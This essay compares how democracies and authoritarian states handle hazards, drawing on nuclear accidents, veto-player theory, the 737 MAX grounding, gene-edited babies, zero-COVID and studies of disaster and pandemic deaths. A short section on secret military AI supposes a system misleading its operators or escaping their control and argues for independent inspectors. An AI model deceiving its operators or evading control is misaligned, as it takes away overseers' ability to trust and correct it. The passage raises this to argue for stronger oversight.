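Officials in London and Washington were about as reluctant to admit accidents as officials in Moscow. Sverdlovsk was the quickest of the five to be admitted, but that took the collapse of the Soviet state. The countries differed more in what other people could do in the meantime. A Utah rancher whose sheep had died could call a senator, talk to a newspaper and hire a lawyer, while a farmer near Mayak had to kill his own animals and leave.

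Speaking out did not guarantee success. The ranchers of 1953 had a free press and took their case to court, but they still lost because the government controlled the evidence. Farmers near Windscale faced the same obstacle when they claimed that fallout had made their cattle infertile. Macmillan told Parliament that "all the people who really are the experts" worked for the Authority in one way or another. The farmers may well have been wrong, but they could not find an independent nuclear scientist to check their claim.

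Victims therefore did best when they had help from someone with expertise or the power to demand documents. In Utah, that help came from a senator in 1968, and from epidemiologists and congressional investigators a decade later. The courts were surprisingly poor at compensating people, though lawsuits did make documents public. Publishing findings wasn't enough either. Scientists had reported polonium from the Windscale fire in 1958, but Britain's radiation protection board left polonium out of its estimate of the health effects until the press raised it 25 years later (Hansard (1983)). The minister said including it made little difference.

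A shared enemy can also make disclosure less likely. Macmillan kept Penney's report secret partly to please an ally, and the CIA kept the Kyshtym accident secret even though revealing it would have embarrassed a rival. Citizens cannot rely on foreign governments to expose dangers that also exist in those governments' own countries.

### Secret work on AI

Armed forces already use AI, and some of the most capable systems are likely to run on classified networks. This could make accidents harder to expose than they were at Windscale or Dugway. Radioactive iodine from Windscale contaminated milk and nerve agent from Dugway killed animals, and anyone with the right equipment could test the milk or the carcasses. If an AI system on a military network misleads its operators or escapes their control for an hour, it may leave no evidence that outsiders can examine. If it contributes to a mistaken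 air strike, the victims will probably be foreigners who cannot vote in the country responsible and will struggle to sue there.

The shortage of independent experts could be as bad as it was in 1957. The people who best understand an advanced AI model usually work for the company that built it, and learning how the military uses it requires a security clearance. Outside scientists can study similar public models, much as Oak Ridge's scientists studied Kyshtym from a distance, but they may be unable to tell whether a classified version has the same faults.

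A democracy can make up for some of this by giving people outside the programme access to it. Legislators on intelligence committees can see secret papers, and a government can appoint cleared inspectors who don't answer to the agency that runs the system. Inspectors without that independence are of little use, as the Soviet committee that supervised nuclear safety from inside the weapons ministry showed. Inspectors also need a way to take a warning to the legislature if the agency ignores them. Inspectors and committees cannot fully replace a free press, because voters still won't hear most of what they find, and a committee may grow too friendly with the agency it watches.

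Governments could also keep less secret. Windscale's managers told farmers to pour away their milk without revealing how much plutonium the reactors made. Similarly, a defence ministry could report that a model had disobeyed its operators, and what kind of safeguard had failed, without describing the mission or publishing the model. Other developers could then check their own systems for the same fault. Some reports would reveal a weakness to an enemy before anyone had repaired it, so a short delay would often be reasonable, but a delay of thirty years is much harder to justify.

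## Are authoritarian governments faster and firmer, and at what cost?

A ruler who needs nobody's consent can ban a dangerous technology quickly, which is why authoritarian states are supposed to be better at acting on warnings. But the ruler can also lift the ban just as quickly, or keep it for years after it has stopped doing any good.

### Veto players

Tsebelis (1995) explains how easily governments can change policy in terms of veto players, the people or bodies that must agree to a change. The United States has three, because the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president must normally all agree to change a law. By this count, Britain has only one when the prime minister's party holds a majority, the same number as a dictatorship.

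The number of veto players matters less if they all want the same thing. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) explains that a president who always sides with the parliamentary majority does not count as an additional veto player, while one from a rival party can block almost everything. The European Union shows how much vetoes can matter. Until 1987 any member government could in practice block a decision of the Council of Ministers. After a new treaty introduced qualified majority voting, the Union adopted hundreds of laws and completed its single market within five years.

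Vetoes also make it harder to undo a decision. Haggard and McCubbins's *Political Institutions and the Determinants of Public Policy* summarises an argument by Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins that governments trade the ability to change policy against the ability to hold to it. Cox and McCubbins use "decisiveness" only for the ability to change policy, and call the ability to hold to it "resoluteness". When many veto players disagree, a ban is hard to pass but also hard to repeal.

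If Cox and McCubbins are right, a ruler without veto players should be fast but not reliably firm, although admirers of authoritarian rule usually claim it is both. Such a ruler may still stubbornly stick to a policy, but others can't count on that.

Each veto player can also demand a favour in return for agreeing, so a ban on the solvent might pass only with an exemption for the factories in one senator's state. But *Veto Players, Intertemporal Interactions and Policy Adaptability* argues that politicians who deal with each other repeatedly can learn to cooperate, which keeps policy stable while letting it adapt when circumstances change. Having more veto players may even help them do so.

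### An invented ban on the solvent

In an example with invented figures, a ruler has to decide whether to ban a solvent and judges such questions correctly 80 per cent of the time. The ruler therefore bans a dangerous solvent with probability 0.8 and a safe one with probability 0.2.

Now suppose that a parliament and a president must both agree to the ban. Each is right 80 per cent of the time and decides independently. A needed ban passes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a needless one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Requiring both to agree reduces the share of safe solvents banned from 20 per cent to 4 per cent, but raises the share of dangerous solvents left in use from 20 per cent to 36 per cent.

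This result depends on what happens by default when the veto players disagree. Here factories may use the solvent until both bodies ban it, so workers keep breathing it if the bodies disagree. If factories had to wait for both bodies to approve the solvent, a disagreement would keep the solvent out of factories.

| Who decides | Dangerous solvents in use | Safe solvents in use |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler, under either default | 20% | 80% |
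| Two bodies, allowed until both ban it | 36% | 96% |
| Two bodies, banned until both allow it | 4% | 64% |

So two veto players can be either the most dangerous arrangement in the table or the safest, because veto players protect whatever rule is already in place. Most new technologies are allowed by default. Medicines are an exception because they need approval before sale.

If solvents are allowed by default, the second body changes the outcome only when it blocks a ban the first wanted. With these figures that happens 16 per cent of the time whether or not the solvent is dangerous, so disagreement between the bodies is no evidence either way. Adding the second body is therefore worthwhile only if p × H < (1 − p) × B, where p is again the chance that a solvent is dangerous, H the harm from a dangerous solvent and B the benefit of a safe one. With H at 90 and B at 10, adding it does more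 harm than good if more than a tenth of solvents are dangerous.

The comparison also favours the ruler by assuming that the ruler is as well informed as the parliament and the president. If frightened subordinates hide bad news and the ruler is right only 60 per cent of the time, a needed ban passes with probability 0.6, compared with 0.64 under the two bodies. A needless ban passes with probability 0.4, compared with 0.04. The ruler is better at stopping dangerous solvents only when right more than 64 per cent of the time. The two bodies may not be independent, though. If both rely on the same misleading study from the manufacturer, they will make the same mistake, and the second opinion adds nothing.

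Once a ban is in force, veto players make it harder to lift. Suppose a government reviews a needed ban five times and judges it afresh each time. A single ruler who is wrong in a fifth of reviews would have a 33 per cent chance of keeping it through all five. If two bodies with the same error rate had to agree to lift it, the chance would be 82 per cent. Real rulers are more consistent than this, but the example shows why a ban that was hard to pass may last longer.

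### Mistakes in series and in parallel

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, generalized this arithmetic by comparing two ways for fallible people to choose projects. In what they call a hierarchy, a project must pass one evaluator and then another. In a polyarchy, it goes ahead if either evaluator accepts it. A polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones, so it does better when rejecting good projects is a more serious problem than accepting bad ones.

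The names are confusing here because a hierarchy in their sense is closer to American lawmaking than to a dictatorship. If a parliament and a president must both agree to a ban, they are a hierarchy for bans but a polyarchy for solvents, since a solvent stays on the market if either of them accepts it. Sah and Stiglitz likewise show that a polyarchy that accepts projects is equivalent to a hierarchy that vetoes them.

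They also found that people adjust to the system they work in. An evaluator who knows someone else will check a project can set a lower standard. Legislators who expect the president to stop a foolish ban may likewise vote for bans more readily. The real gap between one ruler and two bodies would then be smaller than the gap between 0.8 and 0.64.

Centralised systems should also produce more extreme results. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, compares society to a fortune entrusted to investment managers of unknown ability. The expected return is the same with one manager or many, but the actual return varies much more with one. If half of all managers are incompetent, a country with one manager has an even chance of getting a bad one, while a country with ten who act independently has less than one chance in a thousand that all ten are bad.

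Sah uses this to explain why a few authoritarian governments, such as Singapore's under Lee Kuan Yew, were impressive although most developing countries with highly centralised rule did poorly. People who cite only Singapore are picking the luckiest case after seeing the results. Centralised rule can also lower average performance, because one very bad ruler can hold a country back for decades. A dangerous technology makes this worse if a single bad decision about it is enough to cause a catastrophe.

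### Slow laws in Beijing

China's leaders are often slow to agree. The political scientist Rory Truex found that China failed to pass 48 per cent of laws within the period set in its legislative plans, and that about 12 per cent took more than ten years, according to Marginal Revolution's *Authoritarian gridlock* (2018). China has no opposition party or independent court that could have caused these delays.

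Truex explains these delays by divisions within the ruling coalition and by how much attention the public is paying. His main example is the Food Safety Law, which China passed in February 2009, a few months after milk powder adulterated with melamine, an industrial chemical, had made about 300,000 infants ill. Ministries that had argued over who should control food safety now had a reason to settle. The Chinese state can be fast when its top leaders care about a problem, but it might be years before they turn to the factory solvent.

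A delayed law does not necessarily delay restrictions, because Chinese ministries can do a great deal by decree. Truex's figures also cover laws of every kind, and some delays may have improved the drafts. The figures are still good evidence that a state without free elections can have gridlock.

### The 737 MAX

China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX two days before the United States did, which can look like a good example of authoritarian speed. One of these airliners crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The next morning China ordered its airlines to ground all 96 of theirs, according to Bloomberg's *Boeing Under Pressure as China Grounds the 737 MAX 8* (2019). That same day the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a notice confirming that the aircraft was fit to fly. The FAA grounded the MAX on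 13 March, which Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) called a retreat.

Most other democracies fell between the two. Indonesia followed China within hours, and Britain, Australia, India and the European Union acted on 12 March. Russia's regulator waited until 14 March, a day after the FAA, although the country's only operator of the aircraft had already stopped flying it. The order in which countries acted didn't match their form of government.

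Veto players didn't cause the American delay either. The FAA could ground an aircraft by emergency order without approval from Congress or a court. It disagreed with other regulators about how much evidence to demand. China's regulator thought it was enough that both aircraft were new and had crashed soon after take-off, and the European agency called its suspension a precautionary measure. The FAA waited for wreckage and refined satellite data to link the two crashes. It may also have been reluctant to act against an American manufacturer.

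China had commercial interests of its own. Brenda Goh of Reuters reported that Beijing was developing a rival airliner, the C919, and struggling to get the American approval that would help sell it abroad. China was also in a trade dispute with Washington. A Chinese official said the grounding was purely about safety, and the aircraft was dangerous enough to explain the decision without another motive. But a regulator may find it easier to be strict with a foreign product than with a domestic one.

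China's two-day lead brought a small safety benefit. At the rate of two crashes in 132 days, the chance of another somewhere in the world in any two days would have been roughly 3 per cent if the whole fleet had kept flying. The more serious failure came in the four months after the first crash. In December 2018 an internal FAA analysis estimated that the design flaw, if uncorrected, could cause as many as 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. China's regulator inspected airlines and asked for more training after the Indonesian crash, but it also let the aircraft fly. Goh notes that the regulator had traditionally followed the FAA's lead.

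American institutions did better at finding out what had gone wrong. A congressional committee published the FAA's analysis in December 2019, and further investigations exposed how Boeing had kept information about the software from pilots. The FAA lifted its ban in November 2020 after requiring changes to the aircraft and pilot training. China approved the modified design a year later, but its airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023. The delay could reflect caution, the trade dispute or the shortage of passengers during the pandemic, so it is weak evidence of firmness about safety.

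In January 2024 a panel blew out of the cabin wall of a 737 MAX 9 over Oregon, but nobody died. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day and kept them grounded for about three weeks. The United States had the same system of government as in 2019, but its regulator had been badly embarrassed since then.

### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV by disabling a gene called CCR5. This put the girls at serious risk, because gene editing can make unintended changes elsewhere in the DNA. They could also pass any changes in their egg cells to their children.

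The Chinese government did not discover the experiment in time to stop it. MIT Technology Review, an American magazine, revealed the project on 25 November, and the Associated Press reported the births shortly afterwards. He Jiankui had prepared videos announcing the births, so they would probably have become public soon anyway. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, at first celebrated the work on its website as a Chinese breakthrough, then removed the article as scientists in China and abroad condemned the experiment.

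The government then acted firmly. It suspended He's research within days, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. Chinese guidelines had forbidden this kind of experiment since 2003 but set no serious penalty. Since March 2021, the criminal code has allowed up to seven years in prison for implanting gene-edited embryos.

This case shows the power to act but is a poor example of early restriction. The United States had blocked the same experiment three years before the twins were born. In December 2015 Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo. This worked as a ban because researchers need the agency's permission for such a trial. Like any other American law, the measure had to satisfy three veto players, but Congress could add it as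 one sentence in a budget that had to pass anyway.

Openness had limits in this case too. Several American scientists had known about He's plans, and some had privately urged him not to go ahead. At least one had heard about the pregnancy. None of them told the public, and a free press could expose the experiment only when somebody gave reporters a reason to look.

### Zero-COVID

China's government did both well and badly with the same COVID-19 policy. Local officials hid the early spread of the virus, but on 23 January 2020 the central government sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people. Mass testing, quarantine and closed borders then stopped the virus from spreading widely. The policy was effective while there was no vaccine, and it let most people in China live fairly normally for much of the next two years.

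By 2022 China's zero-COVID policy was much harder to defend. The Omicron variant spread too easily to contain without constant lockdowns, while vaccines had made infection far less deadly. Shanghai's 25 million people spent much of April and May confined to their homes, and some struggled to get food or medical care. When the head of the World Health Organization said in May that the policy was not sustainable, Chinese censors removed his remarks from social media.

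The government had good information about the danger of ending the policy badly. Also in May 2022, Jun Cai and colleagues, mostly at Fudan University in Shanghai, published a model in Nature Medicine that projected about 1.55 million deaths if Omicron spread unchecked. They found that vaccinating more old people and treating patients with antiviral drugs could prevent most of these deaths. But in late November only about 40 per cent of people over 80 had received a booster. Officials had spent heavily on testing and quarantine, the measures their superiors judged them on.

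On 24 November a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi, in western China, killed ten people. Many Chinese people believed that lockdown barriers had slowed the rescue, though officials denied this. Crowds gathered in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, some holding up blank sheets of paper to protest against censorship. Police detained some protesters, but on 7 December the government dropped most of the restrictions.

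The protests probably hastened the end of zero-COVID more than they caused it. The government had already loosened some rules on 11 November, local authorities were running out of money, and infections were rising despite the controls. In a democracy, an opposition party could have campaigned against the policy months earlier, and a new government could have ended it without embarrassment. Xi Jinping had defended the policy at the party congress in October, and nobody could replace him for being wrong.

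The government kept the policy too long, then ended it too abruptly. The virus swept through the country in midwinter, before hospitals had enough antiviral drugs. Officials reported about 60,000 deaths in hospitals between 8 December and 12 January. Zhanwei Du and colleagues estimated in Emerging Infectious Diseases (2023) that the wave killed 1.41 million people by February. Hong Xiao and colleagues, in JAMA Network Open (2023), used obituaries from three Chinese universities and internet searches to estimate 1.87 million excess deaths among people over 30 in the first two months. Their range was wide, from 0.71 to 4.43 million, because they extrapolated from a small sample of university staff, who are not typical of the population.

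Many of these people would have died however China reopened, since almost everyone was eventually going to be exposed to the virus. But the government had most of a year to protect them better, and it can fairly be blamed for not using that time. Nobody with veto power stopped it from ordering a vaccination campaign as large as its testing campaign.

Like China, New Zealand tried to eliminate the virus. Its government announced a national lockdown on 23 March 2020, when the country had about 100 known cases and no deaths, and imposed it two days later. A court ruled that the order to stay at home had lacked a proper legal basis for the first nine days, but did not find that the restrictions were unjustified. In October 2021 the government gave up on elimination, under pressure from opposition parties and from Aucklanders in a long lockdown. It eased the restrictions in December, once nearly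 nine in ten people over 12 had been fully vaccinated. New Zealand's government acted quickly and was able to change course, though China could not simply have copied it, because New Zealand is an island country of five million people with one chamber of parliament.

### The technology crackdown

On 3 November 2020 China stopped the stock market debut of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before it was due to raise about 37 billion dollars. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised financial regulators in a speech the previous month. The following April, the competition regulator fined Ma's other company, Alibaba, 18.2 billion yuan. In July 2021 regulators investigated the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed its shares in New York, and removed its app from Chinese app stores. The government then banned for-profit tutoring of children in school subjects, and limited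 children to three hours of online games in most weeks.

Few democracies could have done all this in a year. Some of the restrictions addressed real problems, such as risky lending and companies that punished merchants for selling on rival platforms. But investors sold Chinese technology shares heavily, and tutoring companies dismissed much of their staff. In March 2022 the government promised to support the markets, and in January 2023 a senior official said the campaign against the platforms' financial businesses was basically complete. By then the economy was weak, and officials wanted the companies to invest and hire again.

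The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang explains these swings in her book *High Wire* (2024). In her account, power in China forms a pyramid, with top leaders above regulators and regulators above companies. In quiet times the leaders want growth and cannot watch every agency, so regulators mostly leave successful companies alone and problems build up. When something alarms the leaders, they signal that they want action. Agencies then compete to show loyalty and expand their own powers, and companies have little hope of stopping them in court.

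Enforcement therefore goes further than the leaders intended. News of the damage reaches them slowly, because no official wants to be the first to say that the leaders' campaign is hurting the economy. When the news arrives, the leaders send a new signal and the agencies all retreat together. *High Wire* characterizes the system by its hierarchy, volatility and fragility.

Events in December 2023 fit this account well. The gaming regulator published draft rules to limit how much players spend, and two large games companies, Tencent and NetEase, lost tens of billions of dollars in market value within hours. Officials quickly promised to reconsider. Reuters reported that the government had removed the official responsible, and within a month the draft had disappeared from the regulator's website.

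Zhang's account doesn't explain everything. Parts of the campaign were firm, since China kept the limits on children's gaming and did not repeal its tutoring rules. The leaders may also have stopped because they had achieved their main aim of showing technology billionaires who was in charge. But companies could not tell in advance which rules would last, and Zhang argues that this discouraged people from investing in the industry or starting new companies.

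It could also weaken safety rules. A factory owner who expects a ban on the solvent to last has reason to buy equipment that works without it, but one who expects the campaign to end in 18 months may hide the solvent and wait.

### When democracies move fast

Five days after the crash in Ethiopia, a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. The government announced a ban on most semi-automatic weapons within a week, and parliament passed it on 10 April by 119 votes to 1. The country had debated tighter gun laws for decades without banning these weapons. Its parliament had a single chamber throughout those decades, so having only one chamber doesn't explain the change. Politicians acted when the public was shocked and almost every member of parliament agreed.

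Even a country with many veto players can act quickly when those players agree. Germany has coalition governments, powerful states and a strong constitutional court. On 15 March 2011, four days after the earthquake that led to the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, the German government ordered the country's seven oldest reactors shut down for three months, and they never restarted. At the end of June, parliament voted by a large majority to close every reactor by the end of 2022.

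That decision was also firm. It survived two changes of government coalition, lawsuits from the power companies and the loss of Russian gas. The last reactors closed in April 2023, only a few months late. Courts ruled that the first shutdown order was unlawful and that companies deserved compensation for some of their losses, but did not reopen the reactors.

It is much less clear that Germany was right. The same government had extended the reactors' lives only months before Fukushima, and the accident had revealed little about German plants, which do not face large tsunamis. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha found that coal and imports replaced much of the lost electricity, and that the main harm was deaths from air pollution. If they are right, Germany imposed a mistaken ban in a few months, and its veto players then helped keep it in place for 12 years.

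## What do comparisons across many countries show?

Comparing a hundred countries leaves less room for choosing convenient examples than comparing Chernobyl with Windscale. But researchers usually judge governments by how many people died, and they rely on those same governments for the count. If officials hide deaths, as Chinese provinces did with fatal accidents, their country looks safer than it is. In 2020 Russia had 6.25 times as many deaths above the normal level as it attributed to COVID-19, according to the Policy Center for the New South's *Voice, Accountability, and the COVID-19 Death Count*. In France, deaths above the normal level were 15 per cent lower than the official toll.

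### Earthquakes, storms and floods

Most studies of natural disasters use EM-DAT, a database that researchers in Belgium compile from reports by governments, UN agencies, aid organisations and newspapers. When authoritarian governments hide disaster deaths, democracies look worse by comparison, so this can't explain a finding that democracies lose fewer people. But a free press can make democracies look better, because it reports small disasters that would go unrecorded elsewhere, which lowers the average number of deaths per disaster in democracies.

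In the standard study, published in the Review of Economics and Statistics in 2005, the economist Matthew Kahn compared yearly disaster deaths in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Rich countries had about as many disasters as poor ones but lost fewer people, and democracies also lost fewer people than other countries. Kahn estimated that a country of 100 million people would have 764 fewer disaster deaths a year if its income per head rose from $2,000 to $14,000. Democracies tend to be richer, so it is hard to tell how much of their advantage comes from elections and newspapers rather than wealth.

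Earthquakes are a useful test because governments can prevent most of the deaths by making builders follow safety rules. Keefer, Neumayer and Plümper (2011), in *Earthquake Propensity and the Politics of Mortality Prevention*, studied earthquakes from 1960 to 2005 to learn why many governments don't do this. They found that fewer people die in countries where strong earthquakes are common, since governments there have more to gain from enforcing the rules. Poor countries do less about the danger because they have more urgent uses for their money.

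The type of government also mattered, but democracies did not always do better than dictatorships. More people died in authoritarian states whose ruling party was poorly organised than in those with a well-established party. A party that expects to outlast its leader probably has more reason to prepare for an earthquake that may be thirty years away. In an earlier working paper, the same researchers also ranked young democracies among the worse performers.

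In *Gimme Shelter*, Ahlbom and Povitkina (2016) tested whether democracy protects people when the civil service is corrupt or incompetent, by tracking how many people natural disasters affected in different countries over time. In the 2017 published version (Persson, formerly Ahlbom, and Povitkina), democracy was associated with fewer victims only where public institutions worked reasonably well. Where institutions were very poor, disasters seemed to affect more people in democracies than in authoritarian states. Voters can demand flood defences, but corruption can prevent them from being built properly.

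A more recent study of floods between 2000 and 2018, *Political development predicts reduced human cost of flooding*, found that democracy, good institutions and peace each lowered the expected number of victims. Peace mattered especially for deaths. The Peace Research Institute Oslo, in *Peace and good institutions save lives from floods*, credits a free press and elections, much as Sen did.

### The case against democracies in 2020

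COVID-19 seemed to overturn these findings. *Curse of Democracy* (Narita and Sudo, 2021) compared official COVID-19 deaths in 175 countries in 2020 with the countries' scores on a democracy index. A score one standard deviation higher, about the difference between Iraq and Indonesia or between Indonesia and France, went with 264 more deaths per million people. The average country had 285 deaths per million.

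Democracies also differ from other countries in age, wealth and much else, so Narita and Sudo looked for what economists call an instrument, here something that influenced how democratic a country became but has no other connection with its COVID-19 deaths. Their first was the death rate of European soldiers, bishops and sailors in the colonies between the 17th and 19th centuries. Where disease killed many of them, Europeans tended not to settle and instead set up governments to extract wealth. Where they did settle, they built institutions that limited rulers, and those places are more democratic today. Countries where Europeans had died at higher rates had fewer COVID-19 deaths in 2020. If colonial death rates affect COVID-19 deaths only through democracy, then democracy must have made the pandemic worse.

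By this method, one standard deviation of democracy caused 441 additional deaths per million. Narita and Sudo repeated the calculation with four other sets of instruments:

- population density in the 1500s
- the crops and minerals that a country produces
- whether its legal system is British, French or German in origin
- how many of its people speak a major Western European language, and how well its geography suits trade

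Most of these estimates were between about 300 and 550 deaths per million. They changed little when Narita and Sudo adjusted for climate, age and diabetes, or left out the United States and China.

But there are serious objections to the instruments. Colonial death rates were highest in the tropics, where populations today are young and health services are often poor. English-speaking and French-speaking countries have closer travel links with the places where the virus spread early, whatever their form of government. Some instruments also barely predict how democratic a country is. Economists usually want the F-statistic, which measures the strength of that prediction, to be at least 10. It ranged from 0.7 to 12.6 across the ten versions of the calculation and reached 10 in only three.

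Narita and Sudo admit that no single instrument is perfect, and rely on the agreement among all five. But all five partly measure European influence. If countries with less European influence recorded a smaller share of their COVID-19 deaths, all five estimates would be biased in the same direction.

Narita and Sudo attribute the deaths to democracies having weaker restrictions, covering fewer areas of life, when they confirmed their tenth case. They found no sign that democracies were slower to act, which is the usual explanation, and most of their estimates suggest that democracies were slightly faster. The typical country had introduced its first measure about 40 days before its tenth case, but countries that the virus reached early, including many in Western Europe, confirmed ten cases before almost anyone had considered a lockdown. The virus's early arrival may not explain all of the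 difference, because Narita and Sudo report similar results for average strictness over the whole of 2020.

### Counting deaths that governments did not report

Excess deaths are deaths above the normal number, so counting them doesn't require trusting a government's account of what people died of. If a country normally has 10,000 deaths in January but has 13,000 this January, it has 3,000 excess deaths. If it reports 1,000 deaths from COVID-19, the excess is 2,000 higher than the official toll.

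The gap of 2,000 does not prove that anyone lied. Some of these people may have died of heart attacks because they were afraid to go to hospital, and others may have had COVID-19 but never taken a test. Lockdowns also prevented deaths from influenza and traffic accidents, which makes the excess smaller. A government could also falsify the total number of deaths, which is harder because every death leaves a body and usually a certificate, or stop publishing it, as Turkey did.

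*Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage?* (Neumayer and Plümper, 2022) compared official COVID-19 deaths with excess deaths in 93 countries with reliable death records, from March 2020 to December 2021. The analysis adjusted for age, income, vaccination, the strictness of restrictions and the effectiveness of government. More democratic countries had more official COVID-19 deaths but somewhat fewer excess deaths. Official counts missed 12.7 more deaths per 100,000 people each month in the most authoritarian countries than in the most democratic ones. In a country of 50 million people, that would be more than 6,000 deaths a month.

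The evidence for underreporting is stronger than the evidence that democracies saved more lives. The result for excess deaths in the 93 countries was only borderline statistically significant, and it was weaker when Neumayer and Plümper added 65 countries whose deaths the World Health Organization (WHO) had to estimate. Those estimates may favour dishonest governments, because the WHO's model uses official COVID-19 deaths to predict the true number.

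Neumayer and Plümper also adjusted for the number of reported infections, but a government that hides deaths probably hides infections too. It then appears to have lost many people in a mild epidemic, which makes authoritarian states look worse at treating patients than they were.

Democracy was still associated with lower excess mortality in a study that did not depend on this adjustment. Jain, Clarke and Beaney (2022), in *Association between democratic governance and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared 78 countries that had 4.2 million excess deaths between them by the late summer of 2021. After allowing for age, sex, income and access to health care, they found that each additional point on a 100-point democracy scale went with 2.18 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people. When they also allowed for reported infections, the figure rose to 2.59.

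Only six of the 78 countries were closed autocracies, which hold no competitive elections for national leaders. Another 17 were autocracies that hold some kind of election. The sample is therefore better suited to comparing Sweden with Serbia than Sweden with China. Both studies also end well before the wave of deaths that followed the end of China's zero-COVID policy.

The table shows the main estimates on the same scale. The figures for the two 2022 studies are rough conversions based on the spread of democracy scores in Jain's sample.

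| Study | Period | Deaths counted | Effect of one standard deviation more democracy, per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narita and Sudo | 2020 | Official COVID-19 | About 30 to 55 more |
| Neumayer and Plümper | March 2020 to December 2021 | Official COVID-19 | About 25 more |
| Neumayer and Plümper | March 2020 to December 2021 | Excess | About 60 fewer, but uncertain |
| Jain and colleagues | January 2020 to late summer 2021 | Excess | About 56 fewer |
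| Narita (2025) | 2020 to 2022 | Excess | About 22 more |

The last row is the most awkward for defenders of democracy. *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (Narita, 2025), a revised version of the 2021 study, switched to excess deaths and still found that democracy increased them. The typical estimate across the five instruments was 22.4 more deaths per 100,000, with a standard error of 8, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Underreporting of COVID-19 therefore can't be the whole reason for the original result.

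Narita also answers one objection to the instruments, arguing that their faults would push the results in different directions. But that argument concerns economic growth, and colonial history could still affect pandemic deaths in many ways other than through democracy. The studies that favour democracy compare countries directly and adjust for a few differences, so they may miss others. Neither method can settle the question, but most studies that count excess deaths find no authoritarian advantage.

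Other recent research mostly agrees with this. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, from 2024, found fewer excess deaths in countries with better democratic institutions, and attributes the contrary findings mainly to official counts. *Democracy's crisis advantage seems conditional*, a more recent preprint, found that the advantage depended on geography. Among 29 islands and island groups, the more democratic ones had clearly fewer excess deaths after adjustment for income, population and preparedness. Among 134 other countries, the advantage almost disappeared after the same adjustments. Islands can close their borders more easily, so democratic governments may have done best where they had a practical way to keep the virus out. This explanation is still a guess because the sample of islands is so small, although no single country accounted for the result.

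China is hard to place in these comparisons because almost all its deaths came so late in the pandemic. Maya Tudor, a political scientist at Oxford, cites estimates of 185 excess deaths per 100,000 people in China, 184 in Taiwan and 190 in South Korea. If these are right, China had about the same death rate as two democratic neighbours despite its much longer lockdowns.

### Capable governments and trusting citizens

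Perhaps a government's competence matters far more than whether it is democratic. *National governance and excess mortality due to COVID-19 in 213 countries* supports this view. Countries with effective, law-abiding and uncorrupt governments had fewer excess deaths, but excess deaths were unrelated to a measure of citizens' voice and rulers' accountability.

This is hard to interpret because democracy and honest government usually go together. In the island study's data, the correlation between liberal democracy and corruption was −0.80, where −1 would mean that one perfectly predicted the other. There are so few corrupt liberal democracies and honest dictatorships that researchers struggle to separate the effects of democracy from those of honest government. A free press may also be one reason officials are honest. If so, a study that compares only equally honest governments misses some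 of democracy's benefits.

Knutsen and Kolvani argue that democracy and state capacity help each other. Elections give leaders a reason to prevent deaths and make lying riskier, but leaders also need hospitals, laboratories and officials who can count deaths accurately. Knutsen and Kolvani's results for official and excess COVID-19 deaths broadly support this argument, and the findings about natural disasters in *Gimme Shelter* do too. This makes the argument more convincing than one that fits only the pandemic.

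Trust may also explain some of the differences between countries. In a 2022 Lancet paper, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared 177 countries over the pandemic up to September 2021. After adjusting for factors such as age and climate, they found fewer infections where people trusted their government and each other. They estimated that the world might have had 40 per cent fewer infections if every country had at least as much trust between people as Denmark has, and 13 per cent fewer if the same were true of trust in government. They found no clear link between democracy itself and how well countries did.

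The explanation is plausible, because people who trust their neighbours and their government may be more willing to stay at home or accept a vaccine. But the estimates assume that trust caused the lower infection rates. Trust in government is also hard to measure under a dictatorship, because people may be afraid to tell an interviewer they don't trust it. Trust between neighbours is less affected by this problem, and it had the stronger effect.

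### Democracy and ordinary health

The evidence for democracy is more consistent in ordinary years. Tudor reviewed more than fifty recent statistical studies and found broad agreement that democracies are better at preventing early deaths. In one of them, covering 1962 to 2002, democracies had 17 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 births than comparable authoritarian countries.

Masayuki Kudamatsu's study of sub-Saharan Africa controls for many differences between countries by comparing babies born to the same mother before and after democratisation. Infant mortality fell by 1.2 percentage points where multiparty elections brought in a new leader, but not where the old leader won or there was no contest. This is good evidence that the chance to replace a ruler matters.

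Press freedom also seems to contribute. Qiang Li and colleagues found that life expectancy rose by an average of 1.6 years when a country moved to a fully free press. Countries that free their press often make other changes at the same time, so press freedom probably doesn't account for the whole gain.

Some research disputes the democratic advantage. The political scientist Michael Ross argued in 2006 that earlier studies had left out authoritarian countries with good health because those countries had not published enough data. Leaving them out would make democracies look better by comparison, whereas the usual worry is that dictators' statistics make autocracies look better. Narita found that child mortality fell more slowly in democracies between 2001 and 2019, though a country that is improving slowly can still have few child deaths. Tudor reports no democratic advantage in child malnutrition,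 the prevention of diarrhoea or vaccination coverage. Sen had noticed the same weakness in India, where voters punished governments for famines but tolerated chronic hunger.

### Accidents that are too few to count

No published study appears to compare how often industrial or nuclear accidents happen under democratic and authoritarian governments. In a related study, the economist Eiji Yamamura compared technological disasters across countries and found that they were more likely where officials were more corrupt. But corruption varies among democracies as well as among dictatorships.

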